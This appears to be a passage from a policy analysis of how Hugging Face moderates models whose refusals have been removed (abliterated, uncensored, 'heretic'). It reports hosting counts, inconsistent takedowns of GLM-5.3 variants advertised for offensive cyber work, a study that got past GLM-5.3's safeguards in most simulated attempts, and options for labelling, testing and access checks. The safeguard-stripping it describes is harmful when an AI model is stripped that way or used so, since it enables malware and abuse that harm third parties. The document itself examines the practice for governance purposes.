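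*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news outlet Transformer on 11 November, investigates how the company applies these rules. It reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic". The "heretic" tag refers to Heretic, a tool for removing refusals.

That figure is a count of labels, and other counts differ. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs traced more than 11,600 uncensored models, including compressed copies. None of these counts shows how many people use the models or what they use them for.

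According to the investigation, in early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber." Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different GLM-5.3 derivative also stayed up, though its page said it was built for offensive cybersecurity. Its creators said that it had produced working keyloggers and ransomware in their tests.

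Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model marketed for offensive attacks and not others. Its decisions look inconsistent from the outside. Security professionals also use "offensive" for authorised attacks on a client's systems, so the word alone doesn't prove that a model breaks the rules. But a page that advertises working ransomware seems to fall squarely within the ban on generating malicious code. The thousands of models that simply don't refuse requests are harder to judge.

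Removing altered copies of GLM-5.3 may also achieve less than it appears to. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models. A ready-made altered copy still saves an attacker some effort. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from unrestricted distribution on a mass scale.

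Takedowns can also move a problem elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded image models to Hugging Face after another host, Civitai, banned them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some nudification tools after earlier press investigations but still hosted many others.

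A host could make its decisions more predictable by publishing examples of what breaks its rules and giving a reason for each removal. GitHub explicitly allows material for research into vulnerabilities and malware, but may restrict it in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Hugging Face could similarly allow models without refusals if they are clearly labelled, and remove those whose pages promote unauthorised attacks. Uploaders could get around this by rewriting their descriptions, so the host would also need to act on evidence of how people use a model.

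According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That works for reporting a wrong base-model label, but a researcher who suspects a planted flaw may not want to alert the uploader, so a private channel would be better for such cases.

### Small modifiers and lawful security work

Requiring full tests for every upload would burden hobbyists for little benefit, because most uploads have hardly any users. A host could ask every uploader for a short lineage record and require paired tests only once a model attracts users. But popularity is a poor guide to danger when someone has deliberately removed a model's safeguards, since one capable user may be enough to cause harm. Uploaders should disclose those removals however few users the model has.

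The host could also run the tests itself. If a basic test took ten minutes on one graphics card, testing the 66,909 models with two or more likes in Wu and colleagues' crawl would take about 11,000 hours, or less than five days on 100 cards. Very large models would take much longer, and Casper and colleagues point out that a host must also handle varied architectures and constant uploads. The host could start with the most downloaded copies of each family.

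Legitimate security work is a good reason not to ban every model without refusals. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its own systems in July 2026, it first tried leading commercial models, but that didn't work. The analysis involved submitting large volumes of real attack data. Boudier urges companies to prepare an open model they can run themselves.

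The technology ethicist Catherine Flick thinks the danger outweighs such uses, partly because nobody can control a model after its release, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese account of the Transformer investigation. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for abliteration, wants a middle course that lets people customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions. Permission limited to one field, as in Palette, is an early version of this, but it depends on a provider that keeps control of the weights.

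A host's practical options for files that anyone can download are labels and access conditions. Labels help deployers avoid a model without refusals, but they also help people looking for one. That added risk is probably small, because many such models are already identifiable by name. Requiring users to click to accept terms barely slows anyone, while checking identity would deter more people but exclude some independent researchers. A host could require identity checks only for models that combine removed safeguards with strong hacking ability, and let a security firm that passes them download the file for authorised work.
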